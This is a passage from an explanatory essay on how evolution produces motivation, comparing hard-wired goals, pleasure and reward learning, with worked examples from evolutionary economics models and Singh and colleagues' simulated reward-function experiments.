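# How evolution motivates: hard-wired goals and felt pleasure as a stand-in for fitness

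## Four ways natural selection can motivate an animal

In natural selection, inherited traits spread because they help their bearers leave more copies of their genes in later generations than other individuals do. Biologists call this success fitness, and they count copies passed on through an animal's relatives as well as through its own offspring. Motivation is whatever goes on inside an animal that sends it toward water, warmth or a mate and away from a predator. It has to produce behaviour in the moment from what the animal can sense and remember, whereas selection works on the results of behaviour over many generations.

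How natural selection produces motivation is a question for biology, psychology and the philosophy of mind. It is also to some extent a question for computer science, because engineers who train a program by rewarding it must choose what to reward. The central puzzle is that animals have their motives because those motives led to descendants, yet hardly any animal seems to aim at leaving descendants.

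### A thirsty animal

An animal that loses water all day will die if it does not replace it. Selection favours any heritable mechanism that gets the animal enough water, and at least four quite different ones would work.

The simplest way is a fixed response, a behaviour that a stimulus triggers directly, without a goal or learning. For example, when an animal's body fluids are too concentrated, moisture on its mouth triggers swallowing. Plants rely on similar responses. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a plant in dry ground grows its roots deeper, toward whatever moisture remains. A fixed response takes few resources and works from birth, but only when its trigger is present. If a pool dries up, the swallowing reflex won't make the animal look for another.

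Selection could instead install a hard-wired goal. The genes make the animal want a state, such as being hydrated, for its own sake, but leave open how it gets there. The animal must be able to sense the state of its fluids and choose actions by whether they will bring those fluids back to normal. It doesn't have to learn to value being hydrated, though it may have to learn that the pool lies behind the hill.

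Natural selection could instead make drinking feel good to a thirsty animal. The genes would determine which sensations are pleasant in which bodily states, and would not need to make hydration a goal. The animal would try things, find cool water pleasant, and learn to seek out the places and repeat the movements that led to it.

The last possibility is an animal that desires only descendants and is intelligent enough to work out how to get them. It would drink only as a means to that end, having reasoned that animals without water die and that dead animals have no more young. Once it could no longer breed or add to its descendants in any other way, it would have no reason to drink.

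Philosophers distinguish terminal goals, or ultimate desires, which a creature wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because it believes they lead to something else it wants. For the animal that reasons from a desire for descendants, water is an instrumental goal. For the animal with the hard-wired goal, hydration is terminal and only the trip to the pool is instrumental. A creature that runs on fixed responses alone has neither kind of goal. The animal that learns from pleasure is harder to classify, because knowing how it learns does not settle what it wants.

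One way to tell a goal from a fixed response is to put an obstacle in the way. William James proposed this test in the nineteenth century, in a passage that Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995) quotes. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card that covers it, but Romeo will climb a wall that separates him from Juliet. James wrote that with the lover "it is the end which is fixed", whereas the filings have a fixed path. He also compared air bubbles with a frog in an upturned jar of water. The bubbles rise and stay at the top, but the frog, needing air, searches until it finds the way out under the rim.

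Reaching the same end by different paths is good but not decisive evidence of a goal. Heylighen describes how a swimming bacterium changes direction whenever it senses that the concentration of food is falling. It can reach the food by a different path each time, yet the rule "turn when things get worse" is enough to explain its behavior. Better evidence of a goal would be an animal that takes a route it has never needed before because of something it has learned about the terrain. A species can also combine designs. The same animal could blink by a fixed response, keep its water balance by a hard-wired goal and learn its diet by taste.

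### What selection favoured and what the animal wants

There are two good ways to explain why an animal drinks. The proximate explanation refers to its present state. It is thirsty and has learned where the pool is. The evolutionary explanation is that, among its ancestors, animals that drank when short of water left more descendants than animals that did not. This is true under any of the four designs, so we cannot use it to determine which one the animal has.

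People often mistake the second answer for the first and treat the evolutionary reason as a hidden motive. In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker criticizes an example from the linguist Derek Bickerton, who had written that birds that mate outside their pair usually aim to make babies, while human adulterers usually try to avoid it. Pinker replies that birds presumably do no family planning. They are trying to have sex, and genes that build that desire into their brains get copied as a result.

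Pinker points out that people use contraception, take vows of celibacy and adopt unrelated children, which would make no sense if descendants were the only thing everybody wanted. He allows a few exceptions, such as a fertility doctor who secretly used his own semen on his patients. Contraception, celibacy and adoption are strong evidence against descendants being the only terminal human goal, but much weaker evidence against their being one goal among many, as they seem to be for plenty of people. The argument about birds is different, because an animal with no idea of conception cannot aim at it. Even a clever animal would learn very little in a single life about which acts lead to more descendants.

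### Reward signal, felt pleasure and goal

When natural selection motivates an animal through pleasure, three things are easy to confuse. The reward signal is the internal quantity that strengthens or weakens behaviour during learning. Felt pleasure is the conscious experience of something as good. A goal is what the animal is trying to bring about.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that it is seriously misleading to treat the water an animal drinks as the reward. The reward signal always arises within the animal, for example in its dopamine system, and a different nervous system could respond to the same water with a different signal or with none. They borrow the word "critic" for the part that does the evaluating. Their account doesn't require the signal to be felt, since an ordinary computer can run the same calculation. Whether anything in an animal's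 experience matches that calculation is a separate question.

Pleasure can also occur without a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) observes that in many pleasant moods a person cannot name anything the pleasure is about. Philosophers also disagree about what pleasure is. Henry Sidgwick could find no constant feeling common to all his pleasures, and Gilbert Ryle denied that pleasure is an episode of experience. An animal could in principle pursue a hard-wired goal without a reward signal, by comparing the present state of its fluids with the required one and choosing whichever action closes the gap. So the claim that the reward signal is felt pleasure, or that either is the animal's goal, is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

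This matters for interpreting the common phrase "pleasure is a proxy for fitness." A proxy is something a creature pursues or measures in place of what a designer or, figuratively, natural selection meant it to track. The phrase can mean at least three things.

On one reading, the animal's terminal goal is the pleasant feeling, and water is a means to it. Applied to all motivation, this view is psychological hedonism, the claim that the only terminal goals are getting pleasure and avoiding pain. Some philosophers have assessed it as a hypothesis about the kind of motivation evolution would produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists, economists and philosophers widely accepted simple hedonistic explanations of this kind in the nineteenth century and widely rejected them in the twentieth.

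Pleasure might instead train the animal's wants. The pleasure that follows a drink leaves the animal wanting water, or wanting to be at the pool, though it need never want the pleasure itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Justin Gosling made a related point about people. He said that we often come to want a thing for its own sake because the prospect of it pleases us.

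On the remaining reading, pleasure is a gauge of what the body needs. How good a taste seems depends on the state of the body, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pleasantness can change while the sensory quality stays much the same. When a thirsty animal finds water delicious, the pleasure gives it information about what it lacks. Aristotle thought of pleasure in roughly this way, as an appearance of goodness that can be wrong, just as sight can be wrong in a visual illusion.

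A drug that produced exactly the pleasure of drinking but supplied no water would affect animals differently depending on how pleasure motivates them. An animal that wants the pleasure itself would have what it wants. An animal that wants water, because pleasure trained it to, would still head for the pool, at least until the drug trained it otherwise. An animal that uses pleasure as a gauge would get a false reading, and might in principle discover the error. Even careful writers switch between these claims without saying so. Pinker writes at one point that our goals are about "health and lovers and children and friends", which are things in the world, but closes by giving people "the goal of pursuing satisfying thoughts and feelings", which is hedonism or very near it.

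### How reward becomes learned value

In computer science, the idea that an animal "learns the rest" from reward has an exact form called reinforcement learning. It distinguishes the reward function, which is the rule for how much reward each state or event produces, from learned values, which are the learner's estimates of the future reward that a state or action will bring. In Singh and colleagues' account, evolution hard-wires the reward function because of its relevance to reproductive success, and the animal learns the values for itself.

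A standard rule for building it up is

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here, s is the state the animal is leaving, s′ is the state it enters next, V is the learned value of a state, and r is the reward received on the way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much each experience changes the estimate. The term in brackets is the animal's error, the difference between what it has just found (the reward plus the discounted value of its new state) and what it had expected. Singh and colleagues use a similar rule that stores a value for each action in each state, so the learner can compare actions directly.

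Suppose a thirsty animal walks from a hillside through some reeds to a pool, where it drinks and the trip ends. Drinking when thirsty yields a reward of 1 and everything else yields 0. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. The animal starts with no expectations, so every value is 0.

On the first trip, the values of the hillside and the reeds stay at 0, because no reward arrives there and the next state has no value yet. The pool's value rises to 0 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. On the second trip, the reeds lead to a pool that the animal already values, so their value rises to 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225, and the pool's value rises to 0.5 + 0.5[1 − 0.5] = 0.75. On the third trip, the hillside's value rises for the first time, to 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.225 − 0], or about 0.10.

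| | Hillside | Reeds | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| After trip 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After trip 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After very many trips | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value has spread from the drink to the places that lead to it, so an animal that prefers higher-valued states will now turn toward the reeds, even though reeds don't quench thirst. Psychologists call the water a primary reward and the reeds a secondary one.

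If the pool is dry on the fourth trip, its learned value drops from 0.875 to about 0.44. The value of the reeds still rises, to about 0.62, because the animal passes through them before it finds the pool dry. The reeds lose value only on the next trip. The reward function stays the same throughout, and a drink would still be worth 1. Singh and colleagues propose that, in general, a good reward function captures what holds across all the environments a lineage meets (thirsty bodies need water), while learned values capture what holds in the one where a particular animal lives (the water is past the reeds).

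The rule does not specify what the animal wants. Its arithmetic is the same whether we describe the animal on its third trip as wanting reward and using the reeds to get it, or as having come to want the reeds and the pool.

### Internal stand-ins for selection

The idea that feelings line up with fitness predates this mathematics. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution, argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that pleasures go with acts that benefit an organism and pains with acts that harm it. He reasoned that creatures that enjoyed what injured them and disliked what sustained them would have died out, so the survivors must be those whose feelings, on the whole, matched what was good for them. This gives only an average correlation between feelings and fitness, without explaining how feelings guide action.

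The American psychologist Donald Campbell (1916–1996) proposed a more general idea, the vicarious selector. This is an internal evaluation that stands in for selection by the environment, rejecting a bad option before it can kill the animal. Heylighen gives the example of a bitter, poisonous berry. An animal with a sense of taste spits it out instead of being killed by it. In his last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), Campbell argued that every real gain in the fit between an organism and its surroundings comes from trying variations blindly, without knowing in advance which will work, and keeping those that do. Shortcuts such as vision and learning are themselves products of that process, and each runs its own trial-and-error process, in which the animal can fail without dying. The preface to the same issue quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who write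 that natural selection has arranged the sensations of reward and punishment so that learning normally favours behaviour useful for survival and reproduction.

Campbell held that these selectors form a nested hierarchy. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that one selector can itself undergo variation and selection by another. The thirsty animal fits this scheme. Natural selection selects among reward functions over generations, the reward signal selects among learned values over days, and learned values select among the animal's possible next steps in a moment. Heylighen gives a parallel example for pain, in which an animal that has encountered thorns can imagine stepping into a bush and decide against it before getting hurt.

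Each layer is faster than the one that shaped it, and each can make its own kind of mistake. A sweet fruit, for example, may be poisonous. Heylighen argues that selection weeds out lineages that make such mistakes systematically, and that over time it has added further selectors to correct the crude early ones. He also denies that animals ever combine these selectors into a single score, which conflicts with the learning rule above, where r is one number. The single number is certainly a simplification, but a thirsty animal that sees a lion at the pool must either go or stay, so something has to determine which it does, even if it does not add up points on a common scale.

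Campbell's term "vicarious selector" applies whether the animal that spits out the bitter berry is running a fixed response, pursuing a hard-wired goal of keeping poison out of its body, or avoiding a taste it finds unpleasant. A bitter medicine would distinguish these designs. An animal with the fixed response would spit it out whatever it knew. An animal whose goal is to keep out poison could learn that the medicine is harmless and swallow it without reluctance. An animal that dislikes the taste itself would still dislike the medicine after learning this.

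## Why evolution did not make offspring the only goal

Natural selection would seem to favour animals that want only descendants, because they would never spend effort on anything that did not serve their fitness. Economists have asked most directly why such animals did not evolve. They usually describe people as maximizing utility, a measure of how much a person wants each outcome, so evolutionary economists have to explain why utility depends on food, sex and comfort when selection favours only descendants.

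Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that no real animal fully understands the causes and probabilities at work in its world, and that wanting things other than descendants for their own sake makes up for the gaps. They accept that an animal with full understanding would do best to value descendants alone.

### A bonus for eating

In the model, an agent chooses once whether to accept an option, such as eating food that is risky to get. The agent succeeds, for example by living long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Accepting also brings a bonus utility, y, whether or not the agent succeeds. If y is zero, the agent eats only because it believes that eating helps it survive and reproduce. If y is positive, eating is also a terminal goal.

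The agent does not know p or q, so it estimates each from a noisy signal. Let δ be its estimate of how much accepting would raise its chance of success, and Δ the true gain, p − q. An agent that maximizes expected utility accepts when y + δ is positive, but to maximize fitness it should accept whenever Δ is positive. Individuals inherit different values of y, and those whose value gives them the best chance of success come to dominate the population.

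Samuelson and Swinkels prove that valuing outcomes alone (y = 0) is best if the agent processes its signals flawlessly and, generically, only if it does. "Generically" allows for coincidental exceptions, such as an agent that misjudges most situations but happens to be right whenever it is undecided.

The result depends on restricting the agent to one rule for turning signals into estimates, so it cannot inherit a tendency to trust its information about hunting more than its information about famine. Without that restriction, selection could produce perfect reasoners. Samuelson and Swinkels defend it by comparing how tastes and beliefs evolve. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and if the liking helps, it spreads, however complicated the reason. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those affect reproduction would require trial and error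 over far more variables. They estimate that basic grammar, some of which people seem to know innately, could fit in a couple of dozen pages, while even our rudimentary science of nutrition fills thousands and probably guides eating less well than taste does.

Even with better reasoning, a bonus would still be needed as long as one rule had to cover every situation. In one of the paper's examples, the situations differ only in the chance of success after rejecting. For any single rule, a zero bonus is best at just one value of that chance.

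### Why the undecided cases set the size of the bonus

A slightly larger bonus changes what the agent does only when it is close to undecided, which happens when δ is near −y. If accepting does more good than harm on those occasions, a larger bonus raises fitness. If it does more harm than good, a smaller one does. The best bonus is therefore the one at which Δ averages zero when δ = −y. (Samuelson and Swinkels assume here that the true gain does not tend to fall as the estimated gain rises.)

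The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from their paper. Suppose that when the agent's estimate is δ, the true gain averages 0.1 + 0.5δ, and that its estimates are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. On average, eating then raises the chance of success by 0.1, but the agent estimates a gain of 0. The best bonus y satisfies 0.1 + 0.5(−y) = 0, so it is 0.2, which is larger than the agent's average error of 0.1.

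A bonus of 0.1 is too small. If δ for a meal is −0.15, for example, the agent estimates that eating would lower its chance of success by 15 percentage points, and it would refuse the meal even with the bonus. Such meals actually raise its chance of success by 2.5 points on average.

| Bonus y | The agent eats when δ is above | Average gain in the chance of success, compared with never eating |
|---|---|---|
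| 0 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1200 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1225 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1200 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 (it always eats) | 0.1000 |

A bonus of 0.5 is worse than none, because it makes the agent ignore estimates that are poor but still contain some information.

When the true gain averages a + bδ, as it does here, the best bonus is a/b, so it grows as the agent's estimates become less informative. If b fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the best bonus would double to 0.4. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an extreme case. People can hold off blinking for a few seconds at most, presumably because our ancestors almost never had reliable information that not blinking was a good idea.

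The best bonus can be positive even for something the agent overrates on average. If δ averaged 0.4 instead of 0, with the same a and b, eating would raise the chance of success by 0.3 on average, and the agent would overrate it by 0.1 on average. The best bonus would still be 0.2, because the agent would still be too pessimistic in the cases where it hesitated.

The strength of a desire need not match the importance of its object, and an act can be vital to fitness without having to be pleasurable in itself. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an animal that likes sex and knows how courtship leads to it does not also have to like courtship.

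In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) accept that utilities fill gaps in prediction, but they object to a claim they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that how much animals like an act has nothing to do with how much it helps them. They argue that if animals tend to underestimate good acts and overestimate bad ones, utilities will correlate with fitness. In their simulations, the correlation could be positive, negative or absent, depending on which way the agents' predictions erred, though the reported correlations were tiny, at about 0.012 in either direction. The logical point is right, but Samuelson and Swinkels hardly deny it. They write that options with a large expected value will tend to carry a large utility, and they expect strong urges to eat certain foods and flee dangerous animals.

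### Sex, steak and snakes

An animal can want sex without understanding its benefits. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. An animal that valued only offspring would need some idea of that figure to decide whether an encounter was worth the risk and effort. It would also need to know how the figure varies with a mate's age and health, and that lopsided features sometimes come from genetic damage that offspring could inherit. Mutations can much more easily strengthen sexual desire or make symmetrical faces attractive than provide this knowledge. On this theory, people's desire for sex for its own sake suggests that our ancestors were better at working out how to get sex than at calculating its benefits.

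The same reasoning gives an unusual account of temptation. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak that is ready to eat with one that the agent would have to hunt for. An ancestral hunter who judged a particular trip too dangerous was often right, because he could observe the dangers. His judgment that food was plentiful enough to skip a meal was less reliable, because years without a famine are little evidence about the next year. A single utility for steak cannot suit both decisions. He would go on foolish trips if it were high and pass up good meals if it were low.

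Selection can get around this by making the utility of a choice depend on which alternatives are in view, which economists call choice-set dependence. The agent gets a moderate bonus for eating, plus a penalty for leaving visible food uneaten. In one example, not eating gives a one-half chance of success, but the agent's estimate of that chance is pure noise. The agent can observe exactly the chance of success from eating, which varies between 3/8 and 3/4 for food at hand and between 1/8 and 1 for food that must be hunted. The average chance is the same in both cases, but the wider range makes the agent's observation more useful before a hunt. The best design has a bonus of 1/8 for eating and a penalty of 1/4 for passing up food in view, so the push toward eating is 1/8 before a hunt and 3/8 when food is at hand.

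Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry, and why dieters stay away from rich food even when they are certain they would refuse it. If they are right, the inner conflict is part of a useful design, and not only a mismatch between old tastes and modern abundance. They admit that the pattern is not universal, because with other distributions of risk, the best design can push the agent harder where the agent's information is better.

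They explain some stubborn fears in a similar way. Suppose the poisonous snakes in a swamp kill one visitor in 1,000 and give the rest no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the others ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but people who eat one will probably get sick and learn to avoid it. People who wrongly think the swamp is safe will keep crossing it until a snake kills them. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when people believe they have good evidence that there are none. The numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate why a fear might depend on how hard a danger is to learn about as well as how great it is.

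### Too few births to learn from

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that an individual has only a few offspring, so it has little data for learning which foods or habits lead to more of them. Even an excellent statistician would have trouble with so small a sample.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, work through a simple case. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has those probabilities reversed. An animal that does not know these probabilities tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and picks at random if they tied. A gives more offspring 4/9 of the time, B gives more 1/9 of the time, and they tie the remaining 4/9. The animal therefore commits to the worse option one time in three.

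An animal with an inborn preference for A always chooses correctly and averages 1.67 offspring, while the experimenter averages 1.56 once it has committed to a choice. This advantage of about 7% per generation would double the ratio of A-lovers to experimenters in roughly ten generations.

Food gives an animal many more chances to learn. Robson describes an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor (1978) in which great tits chose between two options with different, unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate reward to find out which option was better, and came within 5% of the highest possible payoff. Robson's more mathematical paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), analyses choices of this kind. If individuals value each level of consumption by the rate at which it is expected to produce offspring, they can adapt to any unknown distribution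 of payoffs using a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities. He also proves a converse, that any rule that works for every distribution must lead individuals to choose as if they had this utility function.

Robson compares such a utility to the scoring system in the chess computer Deep Blue. The program cannot search from an early position to the end of the game, so it scores the pieces and the position a few moves ahead. Those scores can summarize thousands of finished games, just as an inherited taste can summarize the lives of many ancestors.

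The small-sample argument shows that an animal needs help from its ancestors' experience, but that help could in principle be a belief instead of a desire. The animal could want only offspring and inherit the belief that sweet fruit leads to them. Ruling this out requires Samuelson and Swinkels' contrast between tastes and beliefs, which seems persuasive for a simple animal. A taste for sweetness can work in a creature with no concept of offspring, whereas the belief would require that concept and some inference from it before every meal. The contrast is less persuasive for humans, who can learn about nutrition from each other.

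### What the genes supply and what the individual finds out

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) explains that genes specify desires rather than behaviour because ancestral and individual experience provide different information. Food has reliably helped animals survive and breed over many generations, so a desire for it can be inherited. But only the individual can find out where today's food is. The inherited desire leads it to use what it has found out to get food.

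Rayo and Robson argue that an individual with both kinds of information would do best with offspring as its only goal. If the genes could instead specify the right act for every local circumstance, the individual would be an automaton with no need to draw inferences, but this would require an immense list. Robson makes a related point about an animal choosing between pairs of foods. With 100 foods, it would need a separate rule for each of 4,950 possible pairs, but only 100 values if it assigned a value to each food and picked the higher one.

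In Rayo and Robson's simplest example, the individual must choose an amount of some activity, x. Fitness falls with the square of the distance between x and an ideal amount that nobody knows. Ancestral experience points to the amount s, and the individual's own evidence points to t. The best choice is

x = λs + (1 − λ)t

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the precision of the ancestral information as a share of the precision of both. If ancestral experience favoured 10 hours of foraging, today's signs favoured 4, and λ were 0.75, the best choice would be 8.5 hours. The individual does not have to know s or λ. It will choose correctly if it relies on its own evidence and maximizes

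offspring − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

The second term acts as a desire to do roughly what worked for the individual's ancestors. Its weight depends on how much better the ancestral information is than the individual's own. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, though rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many to cross. Ancestral experience is a good guide to large animals with fangs, which there is seldom a good reason to approach. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave more of that decision to them.

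Rayo and Robson (2013), in a later version of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, argue that the strength of a desire depends on how ignorant the individual is of its object's significance. People do not, as is commonly thought, desire things in proportion to their contribution to fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels agree, but the two pairs differ on how well evolution's solution works. In Rayo and Robson's model, the right utility function leads to the best choice that all the information allows. Samuelson and Swinkels' agents keep making avoidable mistakes, because a few fixed bonuses cannot suit every situation. Their model seems more realistic for an animal with a limited set of tastes and, unlike Rayo and Robson's, it makes sense of temptation.

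Both models include offspring, or success in reproducing, among the things the agent values. They explain why offspring should not be the only goal, but not why most animals lack that goal altogether. The extreme case of Rayo and Robson's formula suggests an answer. As the individual's own information becomes worthless, λ approaches 1 and all the weight shifts to the inherited desire. An animal with no idea how its behaviour affects its offspring is close to that extreme, and a goal of having offspring could not guide it.

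### Whether the bonus has to be felt

In these models, the bonus for eating is a number that changes the agent's choices. It could represent the strength of a hard-wired goal of being fed or the pleasure the agent expects from a meal. The equations are the same either way, so they explain why animals value intermediate things such as eating, but not which of the two mechanisms is responsible.

Robson argues on other grounds that utility is hedonic, that is, it consists of pleasure and other feelings. He cites an experiment by Bechara and colleagues (1997) in which people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money on average. Healthy people began to favour the good decks before they could explain why, and changes in their skin's electrical conductance showed a bodily reaction against the bad ones. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the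 brain, had no such reaction and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were bad. This is good evidence that explicit reasoning is not always enough to guide choice. But since the healthy people's reactions began before they were aware of the reason, the experiment does not establish that conscious pleasure or displeasure guided their choices.

Robson's later position is more cautious. Robson and Robalino distinguish three meanings of utility: only a description of choices, measurable brain activity that drives choices, and pleasure. They defend the second and treat the third as tentative. Their main evidence comes from two monkeys that chose between gambles for juice. When the monkeys got unexpected juice, their dopamine neurons fired in a pattern that closely matched the utilities experimenters had inferred from the monkeys' choices. This is evidence that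 the brain has a quantity corresponding to value, but a hard-wired goal would need such a quantity too.

Temptation might be slightly better evidence of feeling. A dieter who is certain she will refuse the steak has a reason to avoid the restaurant if refusing is unpleasant, but not if the sight of steak only shifts the balance of her goals. However, few dieters are so certain, and many who stay away may simply be afraid of giving in.

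### After the animal understands

An animal that learned what causes reproductive success would no longer need the bonus, but it would still have it, because learning changes the animal's beliefs about food without changing its appetite. Suppose the agent in the invented example above came to make perfectly accurate estimates, so that δ always equalled Δ. The best bonus would fall from 0.2 to zero, and an agent that kept the old one would eat even when eating lowered its chance of success by as much as 20 percentage points. Over many generations, selection would favour individuals with smaller bonuses.

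An intelligent animal could instead treat its desires as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels recommend this in some cases. If a pregnant woman craves a food, she has some reason to think it contains nutrients the fetus needs, even if she cannot name them. But they advise resisting the urge to put on 20 pounds before winter, because the risk of starvation has changed. They doubt that our ancestors systematically reasoned this way, and their model leaves out such reasoning. An agent that raised its estimate of a food's benefits because it craved the food, and then added the craving as a bonus, would count the same ancestral information twice.

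Even complete understanding would not give people a reason to care only about descendants. Someone who learns why sex is pleasant knows what the desire was selected for, but this knowledge does not make her want that outcome or want sex any less. As Samuelson and Swinkels observe, she may disagree that the outcome is desirable.

The order in which motivation and intelligence evolved may also help explain why our desires take this form. Robson argues that utility came before high intelligence, because the reward centres lie in evolutionarily old parts of the brain, while the frontal lobes, which support deliberate choice, expanded more recently in humans. Korb and Brumley propose the same order. They report that when utilities evolved before prediction in their simulations, agents always came to like the acts that helped them reproduce, and the later evolution of prediction did not undo this.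 Their agents acted on the sum of utility and predicted gain. Once the utilities alone produced the right choices, more accurate predictions would have brought little further advantage, so there would have been little selection for replacing those desires with better predictions.

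## What simulated evolution puts into a reward function

An animal that knows little about what leads to descendants does better if it also wants food, water and sex. Computer scientists have studied which events a reward function should reward, and how much, by testing thousands of reward functions on simulated learners and measuring how much fitness each one produces.

Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. To score a candidate, they put a newborn learner in an environment picked at random from the range, let it learn from those rewards for a lifetime, and add up its fitness. They then repeat this in other environments and take the average. In symbols, the optimal reward function is the r that maximizes

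E[F(h)]

Here, h is the complete history of a life spent learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and over chance events within each life. The experimenters choose F, and the learner has no access to it.

One candidate reward function rewards exactly the events that add to fitness, so the optimal function can never do worse than that one. Whether another function does better depends on the learner. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewarding fitness alone would eventually produce the fittest behaviour if the learner had enough time, a stable environment and a good enough learning method. But fitness over a lifetime usually depends more on how fast the learner improves than on the behaviour it would eventually reach.

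### A simulated thirst

The first world that Singh and colleagues tested is a 6-by-6 grid, with walls that divide it into four rooms and gaps that connect them. Food is in one corner and water in another. Their locations stay fixed during an agent's life but vary between environments. At each time step, the agent can try to move one square, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step, so it stays away for ten steps on average. The agent gains one unit of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

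The experimenters tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function gave a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. These were the rewards in the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one had some such penalty, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. The higher reward for being fed and thirsty probably means little, because an agent cannot eat while thirsty and so can only be in that state if thirst returns just as it eats.

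A rough calculation shows why a small penalty works. The agents discounted future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a constant reward that continues forever is worth 100 times its size. Staying hungry and thirsty is worth −5, while staying beside the water and drinking whenever thirst returns is worth about −1.4. An agent that has never eaten can therefore learn that water improves its situation, and once it has drunk, it can eat if it finds food. But it still loses a little reward at every step it stays by the water and gains at least 0.5 from a meal, so it will learn to leave.

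A much larger penalty can remove an agent's reason to leave the water. If being hungry but not thirsty earned 0.5, for example, an agent could earn about as much reward by drinking all its life as by eating. Some of the functions Singh and colleagues tested kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best function did, but those agents ate too rarely to achieve high fitness.

The functions that gave a positive reward for being fed and zero for everything else did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this was because they could not use negative rewards to encourage exploration. An agent's learned values start near zero. If each hungry step gives a negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries the others. With zero reward for hungry steps, it has almost no guidance until it happens to drink, reach the food before thirst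 returns, and eat. A fitness-based function that gave a negative reward for hunger could solve this problem, but it still gave the agent no direct reason to drink.

### Boxes and curiosity

In the second experiment, the food was in two boxes in different corners of the same grid. When an agent opened a closed box, it had one time step to eat the prey inside before the prey escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step, and every closed box contained new prey. The experimenters tested about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

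In one condition, the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open, depending on the state of the other box, and a small negative reward otherwise. Opening a box was therefore rewarding even if the agent failed to eat.

In the other condition, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so no agent could gain fitness during that time. The best reward function still encouraged opening boxes, because it penalised a hungry step by only 0.01 when a box was half-open and by 0.05 when none was. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives "playing" with the boxes and could exploit them as soon as the food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based function had to learn about the boxes after the food appeared, so their fitness grew slowly at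 first.

The best function also led to a better way of feeding. Its agents ran back and forth between the boxes, because the trip usually took less time than waiting for a box to close. Agents that learned from fitness alone mostly stayed near one box. Other functions encouraged even more box-opening, but their agents ate fewer meals, as did agents with too large a thirst penalty.

Real animals also seem to find exploration rewarding in itself. Singh and colleagues cite Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys, which worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward, and rats that crossed electrified grids to explore new places. Other evidence suggests that animals don't just learn to value exploration because it has led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to make that connection. The opportunity to explore also stays rewarding without further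 pairing with food, whereas learned rewards usually fade when what they predict stops coming.

Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution would make exploration and play pleasant as well as useful, but their simulations support only the claim that rewarding these activities can raise fitness. The reward was a number in a computer program, and the program could run without anything feeling pleasure. The experiments also did not test whether learning from reward is better than other ways of motivating an animal, because every agent was designed to learn from reward. An agent with a hard-wired goal of avoiding thirst and a good way of finding water might have done just as well.

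### Rewards that make up for a learner's mistakes

A third experiment shows most clearly that the best reward depends on the learner. Singh and colleagues put an agent in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only from the same square.

This agent built a model of its world and planned with it, but it wrongly assumed that what it could currently observe told it everything relevant about the future. It could not keep track of which corridors it had just checked, and its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before. The experimenters gave it a reward of

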